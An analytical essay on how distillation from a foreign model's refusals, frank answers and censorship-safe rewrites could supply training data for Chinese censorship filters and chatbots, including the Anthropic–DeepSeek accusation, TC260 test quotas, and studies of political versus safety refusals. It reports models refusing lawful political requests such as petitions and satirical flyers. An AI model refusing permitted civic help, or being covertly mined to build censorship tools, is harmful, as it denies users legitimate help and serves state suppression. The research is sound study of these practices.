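# Using One AI Model's Refusals and Answers to Train Censorship Systems

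## Background: refusals, distillation and the censorship rules chatbots must follow

In February 2026 the US company Anthropic accused the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek of covertly using Anthropic's model Claude to write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic made the accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), where it inferred that DeepSeek probably wanted the rewrites to train its own models to steer conversations away from such topics.

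Whatever the truth about DeepSeek, developers routinely train one model on text written by another. A developer whose chatbot must avoid certain political subjects needs examples of how to avoid them. Understanding why a developer would want a competitor's model to write those examples requires knowing how chatbots learn to refuse questions and what Chinese regulators expect of a chatbot before the public may use it.

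### How a chatbot comes to refuse

During pre-training, the developer adjusts the parameters of a chatbot's underlying model, which are billions of numbers, until the model is good at predicting the next word in a very large collection of writing. At that point the model has no policy about what to refuse. If asked about nerve agents or a banned political party, it will continue the text in whatever way its training data make likely. Developers add refusals later, in a stage called post-training.

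The simplest method is fine-tuning on example answers. The developer collects requests, pairs each with the reply it wants, and trains the model further on the pairs. Most of the replies help the user, and some decline. After enough examples of politely refusing a certain kind of request, the model also refuses similar new requests. But if every example that mentions explosives ends in a refusal, the model may turn away a student who asks how quarries work, so developers add harmless questions that resemble the dangerous ones and give them full answers. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and it matters a good deal in the Chinese rules.

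Developers usually then train the model against a reward. The model writes several replies to one request, a person or another model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. People score slowly, so developers often train a separate reward model to do most of the scoring. The chatbot learns whatever habits the scoring favours. Penalising instructions for building a weapon produces safety refusals, in which the chatbot declines a request because the help could cause harm. The same procedure produces political refusals, in which the chatbot declines a request because a state finds the subject unwelcome, when the scores penalise criticism of a ruling party.

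A filter is separate from the chatbot's model. It checks the user's message before the model receives it, or the model's reply before the user sees it, and blocks text that isn't allowed. The simplest filters look for keywords on a list. A more flexible kind is a filter model, often a small one, which developers train on correctly labeled examples to classify text as allowed or not allowed.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, point out that a restriction in the serving stack (the software that surrounds a model on its provider's machines) affects only that provider's service, whereas a restriction in the parameters is present in every copy of the model. This matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. Liu and colleagues tested ten models and could not tell from their experiments whether a given refusal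 came from the serving stack or the parameters, and an ordinary user of a hosted chatbot cannot tell either.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest version, a developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts and fine-tunes the student on the replies as if people had written them. The developer doesn't need access to the teacher's parameters or original training data.

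Anthropic itself calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", and gives the example of laboratories that distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. Similarly, a firm that wants a small model to sort customer complaints might, with the consent of a large model's owner, have that model label fifty thousand old complaints and then train the small one on the labels. Anthropic objected to illicit distillation, which a developer carries out covertly, at scale and without the permission of the teacher model's owner.

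As the complaints example suggests, a teacher can do more than answer questions. It can also label texts, score replies or reword a question. In the methods above, labels are used to train a filter model, scores to train a reward model, and rewrites and replies for fine-tuning. Censorship data means any examples, labels, rewrites or scores used to train a filter or a chatbot to suppress political content. This data can come from a model that isn't under the same restrictions. A model that freely answers questions about a dissident can also, when instructed, write a bland paragraph that leaves the dissident out.

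### China's rules for public chatbots

Chinese regulation gives AI developers a reason to want censorship data. The main text is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with six other state bodies and which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", the state's official list of public values, and to keep prohibited content out of their services. This includes terrorism, obscenity and ethnic hatred, which many countries restrict in some form, but also political content that harms the nation's image or incites the overthrow of the socialist system. Because one clause covers both kinds of content, Chinese developers have good reason to handle them with a single compliance process.

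Article 17 requires any provider whose service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, report it, and correct the fault through measures such as "model optimization training". Each embarrassing answer therefore creates a need for new training examples of a better one. For violations that other laws do not cover, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

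Article 2 limits the measures to services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Because the legal duty applies to the service, a company could in principle leave its model unrestricted and do all the censorship in filters around the Chinese version. One of the definitions in the technical standard makes that option much less attractive.

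The measures contain no test scores or quotas. Those first appeared in final form in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. Under this document, numbered TC260-003, a provider going through the filing procedure assesses its own service or hires an assessor, and submits a report. For an in-house assessment, the legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legality must sign. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China followed this with a full national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security are among the organisations that drafted it.

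Both documents use the same list of 31 risks. Eight are violations of the core socialist values, and repeat the prohibitions of Article 4 almost word for word. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The other fourteen cover commercial violations (such as infringing intellectual property), harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. The developer builds a keyword list and three question banks based on these risks, with the following minimum sizes and pass marks.

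| What the developer prepares | Minimum size | Coverage | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords, with weekly updates | 200 for each core-values risk, 100 for each kind of discrimination | None |
| Test questions for generated content | 2,000, with monthly updates | All 31 risks: 50 questions for each core-values or discrimination risk, 20 for each of the others | At least 90% of sampled outputs free of all 31 risks |
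| Questions the model must refuse | 500, with monthly updates | 20 for each core-values or discrimination risk | Model refuses at least 95% of a sample |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 20 for each of 13 subjects, among them China's system, beliefs, image, history and heroic martyrs | Model refuses at most 5% of a sample |

The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from the main test bank and at least 300 from each of the two refusal banks. The training data must also pass a manual check of at least 4,000 items, 96 per cent of which must be free of illegal and unhealthy content. A developer may not use a source if such content makes up more than 5 per cent of it.

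These figures did not change between 2024 and 2025, but most of them are no longer in the main text. In TC260-003, where all of them were, the pass marks were obligatory, while the sizes of the keyword list and the main test bank were recommendations that could not affect the overall verdict. The 2025 standard keeps the 90 per cent mark in its main text, along with the rule that a model must refuse obviously extreme questions and questions that obviously invite illegal content, and must answer all others. The bank sizes and the 95 and 5 per cent marks are now in an appendix of assessment methods "for reference". CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, adds that it is unclear how enforceable the more stringent measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release models. The appendix is therefore best read as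 a description of how an assessor would normally check a chatbot, and a developer who wants to pass will prepare for it.

### What the numbers ask of a developer

The three banks must contain at least 3,000 questions in total and cover every language and medium that the service supports. Writing the questions is less work than getting a model to give acceptable replies to them. Both documents define "model-generated content" as what the model directly outputs, before any other processing, so a filter that deletes bad replies on their way to the user does not help the model get over the 90 per cent mark. The model itself has to produce acceptable text, which takes training examples. The 2025 standard suggests measures that include fine-tuning on safety data and using the test bank to optimise the model before testing it again.

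A developer could meet most of these requirements with little effort by training the model to refuse anything that touches Chinese politics. The model would score very well on the questions it must refuse, and it would do well on the main test bank too, because a refusal contains none of the 31 risks. But it would fail on the questions it must not refuse. The 5 per cent limit allows 15 refusals in a sample of 300 such questions, and the bank has to include subjects that such a model would refuse to discuss, such as the country's system, its history and its martyrs.

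Suppose a user asks why China has one ruling party. If the question is in the bank that the model must answer, a refusal counts against the developer. A frank comparison with multi-party systems might also count against it, if an assessor decides that the reply harms the national image. To pass, a reply must be fluent and sound responsive while staying within the permitted account. Often it will be a deflection, which avoids the question by changing the subject or giving an approved line. A related method is the censorship-safe rewrite, a version of a sensitive question or answer altered so that a censor would pass it. Such replies are harder to produce than refusals. The same stock sentence can be used for five hundred refusals, but a good deflection has to fit the question, and a developer needs a great many of them, in varied wording, before a model learns to deflect reliably.

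It is unclear whether an evasive reply counts as an answer. Neither document defines "refusal", so the assessor decides. TC260's 2024 text directed providers to check what users type "so as to guide the model to generate positive content". That reads like approval of redirecting conversations, but the sentence does not appear in the 2025 standard's model requirements.

The check on over-refusal also has a weakness, since the developer builds the bank of harmless questions and can presumably choose easy ones. Liu and colleagues give another reason to expect too many refusals. A developer who leaves prohibited content available runs a compliance risk, and refusing broadly may be easier than reproducing the finer distinctions of the wider censorship system. However, they found that models moved from refusal towards deflection when the requests were in Chinese. This fits the pressures described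 here but does not show that the standard caused it, because their comparison of Chinese and other models cannot separate the effect of regulation from differences in training data, architecture and developers' choices.

The rules on annotation, which means attaching labels and other information to training data, make a capable model attractive as an assistant. The 2025 standard's definition covers both manual and automatic annotation, but at least one auditor must review and approve every item of data meant to make a model's answers safer. It is therefore natural to have a model draft each item and a person approve it. A frontier model, one of the most capable available at a given time, can draft thousands of plausible rewrites a day in many languages.

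This explains why a Chinese developer might want drafts from a foreign company's model, but it doesn't prove that any developer took them. A developer could have its own models write the drafts, or pay people to do it. Taking them covertly from a foreign company would also be hard to reconcile with the rules that the data were supposed to satisfy. Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires training data to come from lawful sources, and the 2025 standard bars providers from collecting data that others have expressly declared off limits. The standard's own examples are web pages closed to automated collection and personal information whose owner has refused consent, so it is unclear how the standard would apply to a chatbot's replies.

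The authorities seem to have asked for more than the written minimum. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024, in a passage reproduced in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, that the CAC required companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions. Companies also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline to answer, roughly half of them about political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Even the lower figures are ten times those in the standard. The reported figures come from unnamed sources and predate the 2025 text, so current practice may differ. *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test*, by Woo in the Wall Street Journal, reports that specialised agencies now help AI companies pass the test.

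Many companies have this problem. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed the national filing, 446 of them that year, according to the regulator's figures cited in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) adds 48 for January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's entry for March and April adds another 72, bringing the total to 868. Hundreds of other applications call a model that has already completed the filing, and register locally.

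After filing, the standard still calls for a new in-house assessment following every important update to a model, and regulators keep up the pressure between assessments. In September 2026 the CAC reported on a nationwide campaign against the misuse of AI. According to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu had "tightened review of training and output content" for their chatbots as part of the campaign. Its stated targets were false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar material and harm to minors, with no mention of political criticism. But the Beijing authorities also told platforms to get better at detecting new variants of banned material, and a filter model can only keep up with new variants if somebody supplies fresh examples.

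### A narrower rule in Russia

Russia has adopted a duty similar to China's in wording but different in reach. President Putin signed the country's first law on large AI models in July 2026, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The law creates two privileged categories of model, both of which require the developer to be a Russian legal entity and the data to stay in Russian data centres. A "sovereign" model must be entirely the developer's own work, while a "national" model may contain foreign components available under an open licence. Lawyers Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* that models in either category must be assessed for compliance with Russian legislation and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The values clause drew questions while the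 bill was being prepared but remained in the final text, according to Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026).

A Chinese provider needs its assessment before it can serve the public, while the Russian assessment is only a condition for certain privileges. In August the newspaper Vedomosti, summarised in BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026), described the Russian procedure as voluntary, with test laboratories issuing the verdict and a favourable one opening the way to state support and public procurement. Other models, including foreign ones, remain legal. From March 2027, however, the government may reserve certain uses, above all government information systems, for the two categories, which would leave companies that sell to the state little real choice.

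How the laboratories will measure values is still unsettled. TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026) reported that the Ministry of Digital Development published a draft decree on the procedure in late November 2026. If the final version includes question banks like the Chinese ones, Russian developers will need the same sort of data. Those who build a national model on a foreign open-weight one would also have to find out how that model already answers such questions and retrain it wherever the answers fail.

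## Telling a political refusal from a safety refusal

A model gives a safety refusal because an answer could cause harm, and a political refusal because an answer could displease a state. Outsiders can't observe the reason, only the request and the reply. This is true of testers and also of developers who collect another model's refusals to use as training labels. These developers will collect both kinds together unless they have something besides the wording to tell them apart.

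### Three hard cases

Suppose a user asks for help planning a lawful march. A refusal looks political, because the subject is political and a march need not hurt anyone. But if the march is in a country where the police arrest marchers, the developer can reply that the refusal protects the user. That argument has some merit, although the user probably knows the risk better than the chatbot does. Whatever the reason for the refusal, it helps the government by making the march less likely.

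A request to compile a protest leader's movements, along with her address and daily route, has an equally political subject. Refusing it is a safety refusal because it protects her from stalkers and perhaps from the police. A repressive government might well prefer the model to comply.

An insulting poem about a head of state is harder to classify, because it is a crime in some countries and ordinary satire in others. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports tests of ten models, eight of them American, including one from Meta, whose moderation decisions the Board reviews. In March 2026 the Board's researchers asked each model, in English and from Australia, for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of the places, including China, Thailand and Saudi Arabia, enforce laws against criticising the authorities,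 and five do not. The models refused 14 per cent of the requests about the permissive places and 34 per cent of those about the restrictive ones. When the researchers asked for poems or arguments in favour of violence against the same targets, the models refused 94 and 92 per cent respectively.

The violence figures fit a safety rule, since the target's country made almost no difference. The flyers and limericks are harder to explain this way. Google's Gemini 3 Pro would not make a flyer that "critiques the King of Thailand or violates lèse-majesté laws", although the request came from Australia. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused a flyer about the Turkish president and added that this "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", yet it produced all five requested flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. The Oversight Board warns that the reasons a model gives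 are not a reliable account of why it refused.

### Subject, author, beneficiary or harm

Researchers distinguish political refusals from safety refusals in different ways. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) count a refusal as censorship if they can attribute it to the political sensitivity of the request. This test correctly classifies the refusal about the march, but it wrongly counts the refusal about the protest leader as censorship because the leader's movements are politically sensitive, even though the refusal protects the leader.

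In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) distinguish political refusals from safety refusals by who made the rule. They define censorship as "government-mandated content restrictions implemented by companies under regulatory compulsion". But China's mandate also covers terrorism, so a refusal to help a terrorist would count as censorship. The definition also leaves out the Thai flyer, unless somebody in Thailand gave Google an order, and there is no evidence of that.

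Asking who benefits from a refusal classifies the protest leader example correctly, but it can misclassify others. A refusal to plan a dictator's assassination benefits the dictator but is still a safety refusal.

Harm is a better test than any of these, provided it means harm to specific people, such as injury, stalking or fraud. Otherwise a government can call any criticism harmful. China's rules, for example, ban harm to the nation's image.

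A tester can't tell from a single reply whether a model refused because of harm, but can keep the requested act the same and change the person or the place. A model that refuses because surveillance is harmful should refuse to track a protest leader, a pop singer and a government spokesman alike. If it refuses only for the protest leader, something other than surveillance triggered the refusal. The test is less conclusive for a request about a protest march, because moving the march from Toronto to Guangzhou changes the danger to the marchers as well as the politics.

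### Comparing Chinese and foreign models

Most of the early evidence came from the simpler method of asking Chinese and foreign models the same questions and counting the refusals. Pan and Xu wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, nearly all beginning "Please tell me about". They took the topics from events that censors had suppressed on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They put the questions to nine models, in most cases 100 times each.

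In Chinese, the model BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The five American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent. DeepSeek and GPT-4o were tested in 2025, but the other models date from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about current products.

Information also went missing through wrong answers. DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. When Pan and Xu sorted the refusals by topic, they found that BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements, then on ethnic issues such as those involving Uyghurs and Tibetans. It hardly ever refused questions about Chinese leaders and policies; a question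 about Xi Jinping is as political as one about a dissident, but it has an approved answer.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) analysed 156,486 replies in which 14 models described 2,371 political figures, in as many of the six official United Nations languages as each model supported. Only 3.3 per cent of the replies were refusals. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian, and more about Russian-born figures than about others. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen likewise refused more questions about Chinese-born figures. Gemini, with Google's default safety filters on, refused most often about people born in the United States and other developed countries. Refusing more often about domestic figures looks like censorship for a home audience, but a company can evidently produce the same pattern because it wants to keep its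 chatbot out of domestic political rows.

Noels and colleagues use the word censorship without implying intent, which they say is often impossible to assess. Some of the refusals may have been harmless admissions that the model didn't know the person. They also measured what they call soft censorship, in which a model answers but omits a crime or an achievement that at least 80 per cent of the models mention. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but had a high rate of omissions. In the English descriptions, the models agreed on a crime for only 9 of 57 Chinese-born figures, too few to support much of a conclusion about China.

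Neither project compared political requests with other requests that a model might refuse, but Liu and colleagues did. They gave four Chinese and four American models 58 requests for help with political wrongdoing and 58 other harmful requests of comparable severity, on matters such as hacking and illegal goods. The Chinese models refused 88.8 per cent of the political requests and all of the others, while the American models refused 64.7 per cent and 94.3 per cent. The Chinese models' refusal rate was therefore 24.1 points higher on political requests and 5.7 points higher on the rest. The difference between those gaps, 18.4 points, measures how far the Chinese models' additional refusals were specific to politics.

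With only eight models, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Liu and colleagues tried all 70 ways of splitting the models into two groups of four, and in 17 of them the difference was at least as large as the real one (p = 0.243), so the result is not statistically significant. The estimate also depends heavily on two permissive American models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and is −0.9 points without them. GPT-5.5 refused 89.7 per cent of the political requests and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 87.9 per cent, both more than DeepSeek's 79.3 per cent.

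Even with a larger sample, a high refusal rate on the political requests in this comparison would not be a sign of censorship. The requests are for help with things like rigging an election, staging a coup or persecuting an ethnic minority. Refusing them protects citizens from people who hold or want power, as does refusing to track the protest leader, so these are safety refusals on political subjects.

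### The trouble with country of origin

The main objection to all such comparisons is that a Chinese model differs from an American one in its training text, design and customers as well as its regulator, and any of these differences could raise the refusal rate.

Pan and Xu tried to answer the objection in three ways. First, they repeated the questions in English and found that language mattered much less than the developer's country. If gaps in Chinese-language text were the whole explanation, switching to English should have helped more. Second, they compared answers to 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that people in China can discuss or that have a well-known official version. The Chinese and foreign models behaved much more alike on these, which is evidence against the idea that the Chinese models were simply less capable. Third, they pointed out that ChatGLM, which refused least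 of the four, came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, although its academic origins might also explain its openness.

The comparison with less sensitive questions is weaker than it looks. Decades of censorship have removed material about dissidents and protests from the Chinese internet, while material about leaders and laws is plentiful. A model trained on that internet and given no instructions might also do well on the 30 questions and badly on the rest. Pan and Xu's keyword search for refusals included the Chinese for "I do not know", so it would have counted a truthful admission of ignorance as a refusal. They say that their results do not establish that regulation caused the difference.

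A state can also influence a model without ordering its developer to do anything. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State media control influences large language models* that commercial models described China's institutions and leaders more positively when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English. They link this to state media in the models' training data.

### Removing the politics from the prompt

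One answer to the objection is to keep the model the same and change the request. Yadav and colleagues assembled 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, half of them from tweets that platforms had removed or withheld in five countries. The other half came from a list of subjects sensitive in China, which they adapted to several other countries. They recorded how often seven models refused these prompts, then had GPT-4o reduce each prompt to its topics and insert them into a bland question beginning "Can you answer questions about". The idea is that any refusal of this question must be due to the topic, since the question asks for nothing harmful.

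| Model | Refused the original prompt | Refused the bland question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled, 70B) | 25.8% | 11.8% |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% |

DeepSeek R1 stands out because it had one of the lower refusal rates on the original prompts but still refused the bland question nearly half as often. Llama 3.1 8B appears worse still in the table, where its rate excludes the 87 per cent of its replies to the bland question that were irrelevant or nonsensical. Refusals made up 3.5 per cent of all its replies.

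A more general weakness of the design is that the bland question removes the request along with the contentious framing. A model might agree to answer questions about Tibet and then decline every one of them. Refusals that disappear could therefore be political or safety-related, and only those that remain are good evidence of a political trigger.

In two small models, Yadav and colleagues also estimated which part of the internal representation distinguishes political prompts from prompts about other taboos, and erased it. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of the original prompts fell from 63.1 to 14.9 per cent, and OLMo's from 21.0 to 9.4 per cent. This suggests that Llama was reacting to politics as such, although this kind of intervention can damage other abilities. LlamaGuard 3, a filter model, had labelled 44 per cent of the political prompts unsafe, but it stopped working altogether after the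 same erasure.

### Criticism and collective action

A sharper test needs some idea of what a censor objects to. The most influential account is by King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*. In the first half of 2011 they downloaded more than 3.6 million posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors read them, then checked which had disappeared. They compared two theories. If censors wanted to suppress criticism of the state, critical posts should disappear more often than others. If censors wanted to prevent people from acting together outside government control, posts connected with protests and similar events should disappear whichever side they took.

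The results supported the collective-action explanation. According to Lantern's summary, protests and other collective-action events raised the share of deleted posts by 27 percentage points on average, while policy and other news events slightly lowered it. During collective-action events, censors deleted roughly 80 per cent of posts, whether they supported or criticised the state. Not everyone accepts this explanation. Tai, quoted in *Dilemma of Criticism*, argued in 2014 that the party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. King and colleagues studied only posts that censors removed by hand and left out keyword blocking, which is closer to what a chatbot's filter does.

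Liu and colleagues built their main experiment around this theory. They wrote 216 requests from an "ordinary citizen" about 18 policies, from pensions to protest zones, all involving lawful and nonviolent activity. The requests vary in three ways. Each is set in Chinese cities, cities in a foreign democracy or invented towns, with only the names of the cities and the government changed. Each asks for help either organising other people (through a petition, strike or sit-in, for example) or writing or researching something alone. Each either supports or opposes the government's policy. Twelve further requests, about activities such as a charity book drive, served as controls with no political content.

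The place named in a request had the largest effect on whether the models refused. The four Chinese models refused 86.1 per cent of the English requests about China, 24.0 per cent of those about foreign democracies and 28.5 per cent of those about invented towns. Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave a practical plan for a petition in Canada but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. The gap in refusal rates between China and foreign countries was 62 percentage points after adjusting for the other factors.

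The Chinese models also refused requests to organise others more often (59.7 per cent) than requests for solitary work (32.6 per cent), a difference of 27.1 points. Opposing the government raised the refusal rate by only 15.0 points. Even when users wanted to mobilise people in the government's favour, the models refused 53.7 per cent of requests, which shielding the government from criticism would not explain.

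| Model | Refused, China | Refused, foreign democracy | Effect of organising others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 98.6% | 61.1% | +49 points |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | +19 points |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | +42 points |
| Average of four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | +14.5 points |

The models varied a good deal around these averages. For DeepSeek, organising made practically no difference, so the collective-action theory does not describe its behaviour. The controls weaken the finding a little further. Organising a book drive also raised the refusal rate, by 8 points, and the additional effect of politics is statistically significant if the calculation allows for variation between topics (p = 0.037), but not if it allows for variation between the four models (p = 0.26). The effect of place is significant with both methods.

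The Chinese models were also less tolerant of criticism than the human censors King and colleagues studied, refusing 41.7 per cent of the requests that opposed the government without involving anybody else. To check whether the models had confused criticism with mobilisation, Liu and colleagues asked them in Chinese to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95.2 per cent of the requests that involved nobody else as not mobilising anyone. Doubao often refused to classify requests, declining 61 of 72 times when the request was to organise people politically in China. So at least three of the models could tell criticism from mobilisation but did not consistently act on the difference.

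When the requests were in Chinese, the effect of organising stayed about the same, at roughly 30 points, but the effect of place shrank from 62 points in English to 18. Hedged replies that gave only part of the help had replaced some of the refusals. They made up 23 per cent of the political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English. If such replies count as failures to help, the effect of place in Chinese rises to 32 points. Two AI reviewers coded the English results, but human coders who checked a sample of 480 replies found much the same gap between China and foreign countries, 77.3 against 21.6 per cent.

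### What the experiment leaves open

Each model is compared with itself, so a model that was cautious in general, or had an unusual architecture, would refuse the Chinese and the Canadian petition equally often. Ignorance is also an unlikely explanation, because organising a petition takes no knowledge of suppressed events, and the models were willing to help in towns that do not exist. The experiment therefore answers the behavioural part of the objection about country of origin by showing that these models treat the same activity differently when it concerns China.

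Liu and colleagues say that their study's design cannot separate three possible explanations for the models' refusals. The developers may have trained the models to satisfy the regulator, and erred on the side of refusing. The models may have learned this behavior from Chinese text, including state media. Training them to refuse harmful requests may also have made them refuse requests that only look sensitive.

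The American models also refused more often when the request was set in China. Almost all of their refusals were of requests to organise people there, and they hardly ever refused to help with solitary writing. This pattern is consistent with concern for the user's safety, as in the case of the march. If that was the reason, these were safety refusals, even though the user gets no more help than from a censored model.

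Concern for the user explains the Chinese models' refusals less well, because writing alone in support of a government policy is about the safest political act in China. Liu and colleagues do not give a separate refusal rate for requests for help with such writing, but the four Chinese models must have refused at least 44 per cent of them for the overall refusal rate on China to reach 86.1 per cent.

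## How refusals, answers, rewrites and scores become training data

A developer preparing for the Chinese tests can get training data for both its chatbot and its filter model from another company's model. The other company's model may refuse a question or answer it frankly. On request, it may also write a deflection or a censorship-safe rewrite, or judge a text against a set of rules. Refusals are the least useful of these outputs to a censor, although they look the most like censorship.

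### Refusals as labels for a filter

A filter model reads a text and returns a number p between 0 and 1, which is its estimate of the probability that the text is banned. To train it, the developer needs texts with labels: y = 1 for a banned text and y = 0 for an allowed one. The usual measure of the filter's error on one text is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

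Only one of the two terms counts for each text, because the other is multiplied by zero. If a text is banned and the filter returns 0.9, the loss is −log 0.9, or 0.105 using natural logarithms. If the filter returns 0.1, the loss is 2.303. Training adjusts the filter's parameters to lower the average loss over all the examples. The formula has no term for harm or politics, so the same training method can produce a filter for bomb recipes or one for essays about a dissident, depending on how the examples are labeled.

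The cheapest way to get labels is to send questions to another model and mark as banned whatever it refuses. This works fairly well if the two models' developers have similar rules. But suppose a Chinese developer sends an American model 1,000 questions on topics that a censor would block and 1,000 harmless ones, and the model refuses 30 of the first group and 20 of the second. Of the 50 questions marked as banned, 30 are on blocked topics, so precision is 60 per cent. Recall is only 3 per cent, because the labels miss the other 970 questions on blocked topics.

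A filter trained on these labels would be useless for blocking political topics. Cross-entropy is lowest when p equals the actual frequency of the label, so unless the wording predicts the refusals, p will settle near 0.03 for blocked topics and 0.02 for harmless ones. With a cut-off of 0.5, the filter would let everything through, and more data of the same sort would only make these estimates more exact. If the wording does predict the refusals, the predictor is probably a mention of weapons or someone's home address, and the filter will learn to catch that instead of politics.

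A recall of 3 per cent is, if anything, an overestimate. The American models that Pan and Xu tested in Chinese refused at most 2.8 per cent of questions about censored subjects. *R1dacted* (2025) introduces a large collection of prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model censors and other models do not. On such a collection, the other models' refusals would have a recall of about zero. Labels for requests to organise people would be somewhat better, because the American models in Liu and colleagues' experiment refused 22.9 per cent of requests about civic activity in China.

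Filters built for ordinary safety rules also fit political rules badly. Alibaba's Qwen Team tested several of them for its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open-weight filter models for 119 languages. One of Qwen3Guard's nine categories is "Politically Sensitive Topics". The team tested this category on its own set of 1,412 Chinese prompts and 4,038 Chinese replies on political subjects, and considered 862 of the prompts and 2,019 of the replies harmful. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one figure out of 100. For comparison, the labels in the invented example have an F1 score of 5.7.

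| Filter model | Political prompts | Political replies | General safety prompts, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemoGuard 8B (Nvidia) | 5.7 | 26.3 | 60.7 |
| ShieldGemma 27B (Google) | 15.3 | 21.4 | 50.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 17.8 | 17.7 | 82.0 |
| LlamaGuard 4 12B (Meta) | 18.9 | 22.9 | 65.6 |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B (Meta) | 19.8 | 28.0 | 70.3 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 48.3 | 46.5 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict setting | 84.3 | 89.4 | 84.8 |
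| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 88.6 | 90.4 | 88.0 |

NemoGuard's score on political prompts happens to match the one in the invented example. Given the make-up of the test set, it must have caught only 3 to 5 per cent of the prompts that Alibaba considered harmful. Most of the outside filters did far better on a Chinese translation of a general safety test, so poor Chinese can't be the main reason for missing political prompts. The smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, beat filters many times its size on politics, which suggests that the right labels matter much more than model size.

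Alibaba wrote the political test and trained Qwen3Guard under the policy the test applies, so its scores of 84 and above are not an independent measure of quality. The other filters' low scores are still informative because they measure how badly labels made under one set of rules fit another set.

Qwen3Guard can also flag political prompts that fall outside its published definition. In *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of filters for Taiwanese users, Qwen3Guard on its strict setting flagged 21 harmless samples, 18 of them on political subjects. One was a request for the chatbot to speak as the president of Taiwan and give a neutral analysis of the war in Ukraine and its implications for relations with China. Alibaba's definition of the political category covers only deliberate falsehoods that are "demonstrably untrue", which a request for neutral analysis is not. Either the labels were broader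 than the definition, or the filter learned to react to the subject. Eighteen cases are too few to tell which, and Qwen3Guard did relatively well in the Taiwanese test as a whole.

A developer can still reuse the wording of a foreign model's refusals while ignoring which questions it refused. A polite sentence declining to help with a nerve agent needs little editing to decline a question about a banned political party. But the developer could easily write such sentences without the model.

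### Frank answers

A frank answer to a banned question is exactly what a censor wants to stop. Training a filter to check a chatbot's replies requires many such answers, along with acceptable ones. Alibaba trained the main version of Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million samples, 58.8 per cent of which were replies.

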